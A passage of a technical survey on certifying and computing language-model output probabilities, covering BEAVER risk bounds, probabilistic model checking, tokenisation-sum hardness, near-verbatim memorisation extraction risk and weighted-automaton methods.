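Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B, using enough passes for every prompt to reach it. The table gives averages per prompt and the number of undecided prompts out of 300.

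| Task | Tolerance | Forward passes | Interval width | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 176 |
| Code | 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 143 |
| Code | 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 99 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 82 | 0.268 | 118 |
| Toxicity | 0.001 | 561 | 0.224 | 103 |
| Toxicity | 0.0001 | 4,068 | 0.178 | 95 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took five to seven times as many passes and, on code, narrowed the interval by a little over a third. If that pattern continued, an average width of 0.01 would take roughly 100 million passes per prompt, compared with 590,000 for a sampling estimate to within 0.01. The pattern may well change at lower tolerances, but on toxicity the interval narrowed even more slowly.

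The decoding rule has a much larger effect. All the verdicts above are for the model's unmodified probabilities, but deployed systems often sharpen them, for example by lowering the temperature to 0.7, which favours likelier tokens, and sampling only from the top 20 tokens within the top 80% of the probability. With those settings, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to nine, and the average width fell from 0.248 to 0.011. Under greedy decoding, no prompt was undecided. But the decoding rule also changes the risks. On toxicity, 52 prompts were risky under the unmodified probabilities and 31 under greedy decoding, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose its settings.

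### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

The 300 prompts for each task are a random sample from a larger set, so the number of certified risky prompts gives a statistical lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole set. Wadhwa and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. With 95% confidence, each of the five models is risky on at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the code prompts. On toxicity, the lower bound is 83% to 90% for three models, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14% for Qwen3-4B.

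These are only lower limits, because the count treats undecided prompts as not risky. For Qwen2.5-14B on code, BEAVER certified 120 prompts as risky and left 161 undecided, so the true number of risky prompts in the sample is between 120 and 281. The result also describes how often a random prompt is risky, which is much weaker than a guarantee for every prompt.

Verifying models that reason before they answer requires a similar mix of deterministic and statistical guarantees. A reasoning chain is usually far too long for BEAVER, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and computed an interval for the answer given each chain. They tested whether a chain that looks safe leads to a safe answer, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

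On toxicity, chains that decided to refuse usually did not lead to a certified risky answer. The exceptions were 6 of 103 chains for the DeepSeek model and 9 of 301 for the Qwen model. On code, the answer was risky after 11 of the DeepSeek model's 49 chains with acceptable draft code, and after 80 of the Qwen model's 164. In the cases that the team inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the flaw appears, and that line was written only in the answer, so these cases don't show a model planning one thing and doing another.

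For the DeepSeek model, seven of the ten toxicity prompts and nine of the ten code prompts were rated risky after some chains and safe after others. A certified interval for one chain is therefore poor evidence about the prompt, and averaging over sampled chains brings back sampling error.

### Model checking an extracted Markov chain

Other researchers get similar bounds from probabilistic model checking, an established technique for computing the probability that a random system ever reaches a certain kind of state. They turn the model's possible outputs into a Markov chain and analyze it with a standard checking program. The user can state the property to check in a temporal logic, for instance that a finishing step never comes before a shaping step.

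Each state of this chain is a whole prefix, so the chain is a tree like BEAVER's. Ordinary Markov chains are easy to compute with because different histories can lead to the same state. That never happens in this tree, so only pruning can keep it small.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, kept the most probable tokens at each step until they covered a set share of the probability, up to a maximum number of tokens. For Mistral-7B, with a share of 80% and at most 15 tokens per step, five-token continuations of "The player won because" produced up to 260,351 states. Building and checking the resulting Markov chain took about 13.5 hours. The computed probability was 3.65% for text that leans male and 0.3% for text that leans female.

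These figures are exact for the pruned process but only lower bounds for the model itself. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as about a third of it at the end, and the discarded outputs may or may not have the property being checked.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, supply the missing upper bound. Their program keeps each token with a probability of at least 0.5% and stops following a path once its total probability falls below 0.0001 or it reaches 20 tokens. It sends all the probability it drops to special end states. For a property of completed outputs, they prove that

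retained probability with the property ≤ true probability ≤ retained probability with the property + dropped probability

Outputs that have already broken the required format do not count as dropped, because no continuation can repair them.

They first applied this to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Its developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the possible parts. Every version trained on 15% or more scored 100% on held-out parts under greedy decoding. Yet the success mass, the average probability of completing a well-formed plan on the retained paths, was 0.907 for the 15% version and 0.974 for the 70% version.

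The certified interval for the 15% version runs from 0.907 to 1 because the dropped plans may also be correct, so it does not show that 9% of the version's sampled plans are wrong. Accuracy does not measure how much probability lies outside the plan that greedy decoding picks, but that probability affects the certificate. With the 15% version, only 58% of test parts had a certified probability of at least 0.9 of a correctly ordered plan, compared with 97% with the version trained on 30%.

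Spieker and colleagues can narrow an interval by expanding the most probable dropped branches, much as BEAVER does from the start. Five rounds of this cut the median dropped probability from 0.090 to 0.067 for the 15% version, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the version trained on 1%, whose outputs are far more spread out. For the best version, about 1.9% remained unresolved even when the program kept tokens with probabilities as low as 0.01%. They call this remainder irreducible, but with a finite number of possible outputs, a low enough threshold would resolve it.

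The chains for the well-trained planning models had about 16 states on average. With the same settings, the chains for a GPT-2 model that writes molecules in a text notation averaged 13,150 states, with a maximum of 37,397. This model has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, compared with 53 for the planning models, and many more continuations are plausible at each step. Extraction took eight minutes per prompt on a laptop-class machine, compared with under a second for the planning models.

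The intervals were also much wider. For 110 of 200 prompts, the retained paths contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, completed strings had an average total probability of 0.248, of which valid molecules made up 0.084. The true probability of a valid molecule could therefore average anywhere from 0.084 to 0.84 for these prompts. Two-thirds of the completed probability went to invalid molecules, but completed strings cover too little of the distribution to tell whether the rest is similar.

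### Lower bounds on rare violations

Proving that a violation can happen takes less work than proving that it is rare, because a lower bound doesn't require searching the rest of the tree of possible outputs. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look only for harmful responses. Their method requires a safety test that a harmful prefix fails however it continues, so each harmful prefix found adds its whole probability to the lower bound. The sum over the different prefixes found can never exceed the true probability of harm.

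The model's internal activations guide the search towards prefixes that resemble harmful responses and are reasonably probable. Poor guidance makes the bound weaker but still valid, whereas a poor proposal distribution can make an importance-sampling estimate very inaccurate.

With about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, the search found a lower bound above zero in 38 of 40 settings. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response in any of them. The bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶, and a probability of 10⁻³⁴ is too small to matter to any user.

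The true probabilities could be far higher than these lower bounds. Nazeri and colleagues also computed Clopper–Pearson intervals from the plain samples. The upper limits were high, between 0.038 and 0.284, because 1,000 tokens make only about 11 to 95 responses. Across the 40 settings, the median lower bound was about one in five billion and the median upper limit was about one in eleven. More samples would reduce the upper limit, which holds at 95% confidence, and further search would raise the lower bound.

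Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, giving it the same number of passes that BEAVER had used on each prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the search certified 20 toxicity prompts and 13 code prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47 and 18. The search cannot certify any prompt as safe. The comparison favors BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky when the probability of a violation is above 10%, and examining the most probable branches is a good way to find violations that likely. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER never examines a branch with a probability below that value, so for violations as rare as those Nazeri's team studied, its lower bound on the probability of harm would usually be zero.

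## How hard is it to compute the probability of one given text?

A language model gives the exact probability of a token sequence in one run, but computing the probability of a text is #P-hard. The model can produce the same text through many token sequences, and the text's probability is the sum of their probabilities. One sequence often accounts for most of that sum, so a single run is usually a good approximation. The sum is much harder to approximate if it must also include slightly altered versions of the text, as in tests of whether a model has memorised a book.

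### One word, several token sequences

Suppose the vocabulary includes the tokens c, at, s, cat and ats. A model can then begin its output with the word "cats" in three ways:

| Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| cat + s | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| c + at + s | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| c + ats | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The probability that the output begins with "cats" is 0.22. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, always cuts the word the same way. If its standard tokenisation is cat + s, scoring only that sequence gives 0.20 instead of 0.22.

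The number of ways to tokenise a text grows exponentially with its length. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations of the abstract of their paper *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, using the Llama 2 vocabulary.

A program can easily count the ways to split a text into tokens by going through it letter by letter and adding up the ways to reach each position. The same method gives the text's total probability under a Markov chain, but not under a language model, because a language model's next-token probabilities can depend on how all the earlier text was split.

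### Why the sum is hard to compute

Geh and colleagues prove hardness by encoding a 3-SAT formula in the choice of how to split a text into tokens. Their text is "abc" repeated once for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary is a, ab, bc, c and d, so each "abc" splits as either a + bc or ab + c, and this choice sets its variable to true or false. The model gives each d a high probability if the variable settings satisfy the corresponding clause and a low probability otherwise.

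With 0.9 as the high probability and 0.025 as the low one, some tokenisation has a probability above a certain threshold exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether the most likely tokenisation exceeds a given threshold is therefore NP-complete. For the text's probability, which is the sum over all tokenisations, Geh and colleagues make the low probability so small that all the failing tokenisations together contribute less than a tenth as much as one satisfying tokenisation. Dividing the text's probability by that of one satisfying tokenisation and rounding then gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the text's probability is #P-hard. It also has no FPRAS unless NP = RP, because the text is more than ten times as probable when the formula is satisfiable as when it is not.

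The proofs assume that the class of models can give the tokens of a sequence any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and that these probabilities can be computed in polynomial time. Excluding 0 and 1 makes the result compatible with softmax. However, the #P-hardness proof, like the one for relative error, needs scores that spread further apart as the formula grows. The proof for the most likely tokenisation doesn't, because it uses fixed probabilities.

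### How much the standard tokenisation misses

Developers normally train a model only on standard tokenisations, so it learns to give the others little probability. Geh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M. The word "Tokens" has 52 tokenisations under Llama 2, and the standard one has most of the probability. They also searched for the most likely tokenisation of a sentence, adding words gradually and allowing up to an hour per search. They never found one more likely than the standard tokenisation, but as the sentence grew, the search soon became too slow to finish in that time.

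Some rare or invented words are exceptions, because the standard tokenisation has less than half of their probability. Gemma's tokeniser cuts "tongueless" into tong + uel + ess, which has 47% of the word's probability, while tongue + less has 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenisation has 0.04% and another has 99.5%. Scoring only the standard one would make this word look about 2,500 times less likely than it is.

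For longer texts, Geh and colleagues estimated the sum by importance sampling. Their proposal distribution works like Boyd and colleagues', allowing only tokens that match the text at each step. None of the estimates was meaningfully higher than the probability of the standard tokenisation. This is good evidence that other tokenisations add little probability for the short exam answers they tested, but the estimates are not upper bounds, because a sampler can miss a probable tokenisation that starts with an improbable token.

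The proposal comes from *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether it is safe to ignore the other tokenisations. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) had argued that summing over them all is more principled. Chirkova and colleagues found that ignoring them changed the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the text's probability, by at most 0.5% in most cases, and by more for texts with long, complex words. A 0.5% change in the log-likelihood can still be a large change in the probability itself. For a text with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, it is a factor of e², or about 7.

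Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues found a far larger gap in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024). On the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.66 bits per byte with the standard tokenisation alone, compared with 0.53 when they added up the probabilities of several tokenisations. The difference over the whole passage is roughly 500 bits, a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. They attribute it to the probability of non-standard tokenisations, which they say are often the most likely ones for this text. This result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Small losses accumulate over a long passage, but the gap is also large in proportion, at about 19% of the log-likelihood compared with the 0.5% that Chirkova's team found typical. The models and texts differed, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

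The probability of the standard tokenisation is a lower bound on the probability of the text, and adding the probabilities of other tokenisations raises that bound. A leak test that relies on a single run may therefore underestimate the risk that the model will write a password.

### Probabilities over characters and bytes

One way to avoid the problem is to convert the model into one that predicts characters or bytes. To find the probability that an output begins with a given string, Vieira and colleagues add up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the string, including those whose last token runs past its end. They call this set of sequences the string's covering. In the toy example, the covering of "cat" is cat, c + at and c + ats, with a total probability of 0.53. Since "cats" has probability 0.22, the next letter after "cat" is s with probability 0.22/0.53, or about 0.42.

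The full sum is exact but can take exponential time. For GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, although the one ending in the token for "world" has 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore also use a beam search that keeps only the K most probable groups of token sequences after each character, which makes the running time linear in the length of the string. On Llama 3.1 8B, this processed 36 bytes a second with K = 2 and about 6 with K = 64. The next-byte predictions barely changed between those settings, but they measured the error against the same method with K = 128, not the exact sum. They expect the method to need much larger beams for models trained on randomly varied tokenisations, which spread probability over more tokenisations.

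*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets an exact answer quickly by assuming that the model never writes a non-standard token sequence. Its method, ByteSampler, works for byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokeniser, which builds tokens by merging neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. Under this encoding, a sequence is standard exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is, so only the last few bytes of a string can be cut in more than one way, depending on what comes next. In the paper's test, ByteSampler processed an average of 24.2 tokens per string, compared with 23.5 for ordinary scoring and 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering. The pairwise rule fails for Unigram and WordPiece tokenisers.

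This speed is compatible with the #P-hardness theorem because ByteSampler leaves out most of the sum that makes the problem hard. A deterministic tokeniser has only one standard tokenisation of Geh's "abcabc…ddd" text, so ByteSampler would leave out the tokenisations that encode the other assignments. For a trained model, the result is exact except for any probability the model gives to non-standard sequences.

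A developer can make the assumption true by changing the model. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes ways to force the probability of non-standard sequences to zero, so one tokenisation gives the whole probability of the text. The answer then applies to the changed model, not the original. Models trained directly on bytes, such as those in *Byte Language Models* (2026), predict every byte separately, so each text has only one sequence to score.

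Other conversions accept some error to save computation. The method in *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which trains byte models to imitate token models, is exact for the first byte of each token but approximate for later bytes, because it drops some alternative tokenisations. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) warns that such errors compound when someone multiplies byte probabilities to score another model's tokens. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to other units, such as whole words, but at the most accurate settings some models could not finish all the test paragraphs.

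The probability of a text also depends on how the prompt is tokenised. Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B gives the single token for "world" a probability of 0.03 after the prompt "Hello", but gives the token "ld" a probability of only 0.0005 after "Hello wor". The tokeniser never splits "world" after "wor", so the model did not see that split in training. To predict a deployed system's behaviour, a verifier has to use the same prompt tokens as the system, even if they split the text oddly.

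### Reproducing a text with a few changes

Language models can memorise passages from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Running the model once over all 100 tokens gives the exact probability of that continuation. But a copy with one comma missing raises much the same privacy and copyright concerns, so *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) studies the total probability of all 50-token continuations within a few edits of the original.

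They measure the difference mainly by Levenshtein distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Because they count edits in tokens, an output with the right text but a different tokenisation counts as an altered copy.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million continuations with at most one replaced token and 1.25 trillion with at most two. With at most five, the limit in the main experiments, there are about 7 × 10²⁸, not counting insertions and deletions. For any fixed number of edits, the number of continuations grows only polynomially with the length and the vocabulary, so the sum counts as easy in complexity theory, even though with five edits it has far too many terms to list.

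The sum is #P-hard if the number of edits can grow with the length of the text. We can show this by changing Pachet and Roy's model so that, after its m random bits, it writes more than m copies of one marker if the bits satisfy the formula, and the same number of copies of another marker if they do not. The target text is m zeros followed by the row of first markers. An output is then within m edits of the target exactly when its bits satisfy the formula.

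### Beam search instead of sampling

Cooper and colleagues use a beam search to compute a lower bound on the probability that a model outputs a continuation within five edits of the original. They assume top-40 sampling, in which the model chooses each token from the 40 most probable. The search extends 20 beginnings by each of their 40 possible next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable results and repeats. At the last step it keeps all 800 continuations. The bound is the sum of the exact probabilities of those that are close enough to the original.

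A variant also drops beginnings that can no longer end within the allowed distance, which makes room for better candidates. It adds the probability of the viable beginnings it dropped to get an upper bound as well, but this bound is often loose.

The table shows how many tokens the model has to process for one passage under each method.

| Method | Tokens processed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring run | 100 | exact probability of the unaltered continuation |
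| Beam search | 1,030 | lower bound that includes altered copies |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of at least one copy, if the probability is 0.001 |
| 100,000 samples | 4.9 million | estimate with a standard error of 10%, if the probability is 0.001 |

Beam search suits memorised text because the model usually gives one next token a high probability. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.87, and at least 41 of its tokens must be the model's most probable next token. Such a continuation will usually stay among the 20 best, but the search is guaranteed to keep it only if its running probability stays above 1/21. If the total is spread over thousands of improbable variants, the bound could be far too low.

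On one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound for Llama 2 7B was about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples per run. On another passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of reproducing the text exactly and at least a 72% chance of reproducing it within five edits.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of them exactly and 1.62% within five edits. With top-40 sampling, the search found 1.42% extractable exactly and 2.57% within five edits. For 5,000 passages from articles written after the model's training data ended, the rates were close to zero.

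Larger models memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby*. The search found 240 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B, 535 for the 13B version and 4,324 for the 70B version. For the largest model, 1,606 of these passages fell below the threshold when only exact copies counted, and 1,289 of them had an exact-copy probability of zero because top-40 sampling excluded at least one of their tokens. Many of the near-copies differed only trivially from the original. In one case, a near-copy with probability 0.78 differed only by a space after a dash. These counts are all lower limits because the search can miss extractable passages.

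Some text is easy to predict, so a high probability does not by itself prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore compares each passage with similar text that the model could not have seen. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen Wikipedia articles about 24% as often as it reproduced those of articles it had trained on. Fifty-token passages are much harder to guess, so for Llama 3.1 70B on books, a probability above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, was enough to indicate memorisation. One scoring run can measure a probability that small, but no feasible number of samples would produce the passage. The paper's definition of extractable memorisation therefore also requires that the model be nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts.

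## Which probabilities can be computed when the model is a finite automaton?

If the model is a hidden Markov model (HMM) and a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can check the property, an algorithm can compute the exact probability that an output has the property in polynomial time, even when outputs have no maximum length. This includes the probability of a text over all its tokenisations, which is #P-hard to compute for general autoregressive models. If the checking automaton is nondeterministic, computing the exact probability is #P-hard, but a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) can estimate it. Some questions that range over all strings cannot be answered by any algorithm.

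### How an automaton gives a string a probability

A finite automaton reads a string one token at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. In a weighted automaton, each move has a number called its weight, and each state has a weight for starting there and another for stopping there. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the weight of a string is the sum over all paths that read it.

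Matrices give a compact way to write this sum. Let λ be the row of starting weights and μ the column of stopping weights. For each token a, let M(a) be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the weight of moving from s to s′ on a. Then

weight(x₁ … xₙ) = λ M(x₁) M(x₂) … M(xₙ) μ

Multiplying from left to right requires storing only one number per state. With m states, the calculation takes about n × m² multiplications, even though there may be up to mⁿ⁺¹ paths.

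In a probabilistic automaton, no weight is negative, the starting weights add up to 1, and at each state the weights of stopping and of all moves from that state add up to 1. Such an automaton can generate strings by choosing each move at random. An HMM is a probabilistic automaton whose states are hidden from anyone who sees only the output.

*On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) gives a two-state example. From the first state, the model writes a and stays with probability 1/3, writes a and moves to the second state with probability 1/3, and otherwise writes b. From the second state, it writes a and stays with probability 1/2, or stops. Two paths write "aa" and then stop. The model can stay and then move, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18, or move and then stay, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The string's probability is the sum,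 5/36.

### Pairing the model with a checking automaton

A DFA can check many simple properties, such as whether an output has exactly 50 tokens, contains a given string or follows a date format. It can also search for a list of thousands of exact strings at once, using at most about one state per character in the list. BEAVER's privacy task used a property of this kind.

To compute a property's probability, we run the model and the DFA side by side. Each state of the combined machine, called the product, pairs a model state with a DFA state. When the model writes a token, the DFA reads it, and the joint move has the same weight as the model's move. Since a DFA has exactly one run on each string, every string keeps its original probability. The property's probability is the total weight of the paths on which the model stops while the DFA is in an accepting state.

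If outputs have at most L tokens, a program can compute this total one token at a time. For each pair of a model state and a DFA state, it stores the total probability of all beginnings of length t that lead to that pair. To get the totals for length t + 1, it multiplies each stored total by the weight of each possible move and adds up the results that lead to the same pair. With m model states, d DFA states and V tokens, this takes at most about L × m² × d × V multiplications.

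Suppose a model writes a, b or stops with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at the start and after every a. After a b, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We want the probability that "bb" appears in the output. The DFA only has to track whether "bb" has already appeared and, if not, whether the last token was b.

| Tokens written | No "bb" yet, last token not b | No "bb" yet, last token b | "bb" has appeared |
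|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.030 | 0.250 |

For example, in the row for two tokens, 0.59 is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, and 0.06 is 0.2 × 0.3. The remaining probability in each row is for outputs that stopped without "bb". The probability that the output contains "bb" is 0.250 with a limit of 10 tokens and about 0.293 with a limit of 20.

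*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) applies this recursion to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. At each stage, the network's current guess is a separate probability distribution for each position. In one example, the text has to be "cat" or "cut". The guess gives c a probability of 0.7 in the first position, a and u probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 in the second, and t a probability of 0.5 in the third, so the probability of a valid text is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. The program then adjusts the guess to raise this probability. The computed probability is exact for the current guess, but the guess changes as refinement continues. Between 68% and 96% of the final outputs met their constraints.

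Kim and his co-authors also had to convert a DFA that reads characters into an automaton that reads tokens. They add a move for each token that spells a valid sequence of characters, so the new automaton accepts every tokenisation of a valid string. The same conversion solves the tokenisation problem for an HMM over tokens. The DFA for a given text has one state for each position in the text and one for mismatches. Once converted, it accepts exactly the token sequences that spell the text, and its product with the HMM gives the text's total probability in polynomial time.

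### Outputs of any length

Without a length limit, there are infinitely many layers, but the probability can still be found from a finite set of equations, one for each pair of states. For each pair, let x be the probability that an output continuing from that pair will have the property. Then x equals the probability of stopping immediately with the property, plus the sum over all moves of the move's probability times the value of x at the pair it leads to.

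In the example, let x₀ be the value at the start or after an a, and x₁ the value after a single b, both with no "bb" so far. Once "bb" has appeared, the value is 1, because the output is certain to end eventually. The equations are

x₀ = 0.7x₀ + 0.2x₁

x₁ = 0.5x₀ + 0.3

The first equation gives x₀ = ⅔x₁. Substituting this into the second gives x₁ = 0.45, so the probability that "bb" ever appears is exactly x₀ = 0.30.

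In general the system has m × d unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves it in a number of steps proportional to (m × d)³. For an HMM with 100 states and a DFA with 20, that is about 8 × 10⁹ steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, 2026) reduces the work by solving separately for each group of states that can all reach one another.

The equations can have more than one solution if the model can reach a state from which it can never finish. For example, a state that writes the letter *a* forever gives the equation x = x. The correct solution is the smallest nonnegative one, which is 0 here because the output never finishes. *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (Geißler and Winkler, 2025) shows that linear programming finds this solution in polynomial time. The paper uses the product with a DFA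 to compute the exact distribution of a program's variables given an observation, such as a customer having filed at least two insurance claims.

The values of x can also be used to sample only outputs that have the property. Agarwal proves that any automaton with non-negative weights and a finite, non-zero total can be rescaled into a probabilistic automaton, after removing states that no complete path uses. The rescaling multiplies each move's weight by the value of x at its destination and divides it by the value at its origin. In the example, the chance of starting with b becomes 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.3, and the chance of stopping immediately becomes 0. After a single b, the chance of a second b rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 1 / 0.45, or two-thirds. Every output of the rescaled model contains "bb", and the relative probabilities of these outputs are the same as before. Pachet and Roy showed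 that this exact constrained sampling is hard for general autoregressive models.

### Why a bounded summary of the past is enough

All these calculations work because the current pair of states, one from the model and one from the DFA, is a bounded summary of the past. As in a Markov chain, one running total can cover all prefixes that lead to the same pair.

Some autoregressive models have no small summary. Suppose Pachet and Roy's model writes 300 random bits and then checks whether the last 150 repeat the first 150. An automaton that reproduces this behaviour needs a different state for each possible first half, so it has at least 2¹⁵⁰ states, or about 10⁴⁵. The sum is still easy to compute, because the halves match with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The lack of a small summary therefore rules out the automaton method but does not make every such sum hard.

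The probability can sometimes be computed exactly even when no bounded summary of the text is enough to check the property. For example, no DFA can check whether brackets balance at any depth, but a context-free grammar can describe balanced brackets. Such a grammar builds strings using rules that replace one symbol with others, such as "a balanced text can be two balanced texts side by side". Marzouk and de La Higuera (2022), in *Marginal Inference queries in Hidden Markov Models under context-free grammar constraints*, compute the exact probability that an HMM's output fits a grammar if the grammar is unambiguous. A grammar is unambiguous if it can build each string in only one way.

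Their program stores a total for each combination of grammar symbol, segment length and hidden states at the segment's two ends. It computes the totals for longer segments by combining the totals for two shorter segments in every possible way. For long outputs, the number of operations grows in proportion to the product of the grammar's size, the cube of the number of hidden states and the square of the output length. With 100 rules, 50 hidden states and 200 tokens, the program needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations.

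### Properties with many runs per string

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several possible moves on the same token. It accepts a string if at least one of its runs ends in an accepting state. For example, a two-state NFA can check whether a bit string contains a 1 by switching to its accepting state at any one of the 1s and staying there, so it has one accepting run on 100 but three on 111.

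Pairing this NFA with a model would count 111 three times, once for each accepting run. The NFA accepts seven of the eight three-bit strings, with 12 accepting runs in total. If the bits are fair coin flips, adding up the runs gives a "probability" of 12/8 = 1.5 instead of the correct 7/8.

Converting the NFA to a DFA removes the duplicates, but a DFA may need up to 2ᵐ states to replace an NFA with m states. If the NFA is fixed, the conversion is done only once, and the remaining work grows only polynomially with the output length. If the NFA is part of the input, computing the probability is #P-hard, even for a very simple model. Marzouk and de La Higuera point out that an HMM with one state can give every string of length L the same probability. The probability of acceptance then gives the number of accepted strings, and counting the strings that an NFA accepts is #P-complete.

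*On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (Amarilli, Monet and colleagues, 2025) studies strings whose letters are independent, each with its own distribution. It proves that computing the probability that such a string has a given property is #P-hard, even if the property is that the string contains a match for one pattern of fixed letters and wildcards that match any letter.

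The proof starts from a list of alternatives, each of which requires certain variables to be true. Counting the assignments that satisfy at least one alternative is #P-hard. The string contains a block of random bits, one for each variable, with blocks of 1s on both sides and markers between the blocks. The pattern lists all the alternatives in a row, with a 1 for each required variable and a wildcard for each of the others. The markers allow the pattern to line up with the string in only a few ways, each placing a different alternative against the random bits. The other alternatives fall on blocks of 1s, which always match. The string therefore contains the pattern exactly when the random bits satisfy at least one alternative.

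Nondeterminism makes these probabilities hard to compute only when a string can have more than one accepting run. An NFA with 21 states can check whether the twentieth bit from the end is a 1 by guessing when it has reached that bit. An equivalent DFA needs about a million states because it has to remember the last 20 bits. But the NFA has exactly one accepting run for each string it accepts, so adding up the probabilities of its accepting runs gives the correct probability.

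Amarilli and colleagues extend this to NFAs with at most k accepting runs per string, for any fixed k. Their algorithm builds further automata whose runs correspond to ordered groups of two, three or more different runs of the original. Let S₁ be the expected number of accepting runs on a random string, S₂ the expected number of ordered pairs of different runs, and so on. For k = 3, their method is equivalent to the formula

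P(accepted) = S₁ − S₂/2 + S₃/6

For the NFA that checks for a 1 in three random bits, S₁ and S₂ are both 1.5 and S₃ is 0.75, so the probability is 1.5 − 1.5/2 + 0.75/6 = 7/8.

The running time grows as the automaton's size to the power 4k, multiplied by the length of the string. With a size of 100 and k = 3, this is 10²⁴ for each letter. The formula does not require the letters to be independent, so it also works for an HMM.

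For context-free grammars, unlike for automata, the problem is already hard when a string can be built in two ways. Marzouk and de La Higuera prove NP-hardness when the model is an HMM and the grammar has this degree of ambiguity. Amarilli and colleagues prove #P-hardness when letters are drawn independently and the language is a fixed union of two languages with unambiguous grammars. The probability that a string fits either grammar is the sum of the probabilities that it fits each one, minus the probability that it fits both. For two automata, a product automaton checks both conditions at once, but there may be no context-free grammar for the strings that fit two context-free grammars.

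### Counting each string once by sampling

Although exact counting is hard for NFAs, there is an FPRAS for the number of accepted strings of length n. A simpler method, which works if no string has too many accepting runs, is to draw a random accepting run and correct for the number of runs its string has. But if one string has 2ⁿ runs and 2ⁿᐟ² other strings have one each, almost every draw gives the same string, and the estimate misses nearly all the others.

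*#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019) gave the first polynomial-time method. For each length from 0 to n in turn, the method estimates how many different strings of that length can lead to each state. It also keeps a random sample of those strings for each state and uses the samples to correct for overlaps at the next length.

Suppose two states, r₁ and r₂, both lead to state q on the token 0. Sixty strings reach r₁ and 50 reach r₂, including 20 that reach both. Adding 60 and 50 would give 110 strings for q, but the correct number is 90. The algorithm estimates the overlap by sampling strings that reach r₂ and running the NFA on each to check whether it also reaches r₁. If 40% of the sample does, the algorithm counts only the other 60% of the 50 strings, which gives 60 + 30 = 90.

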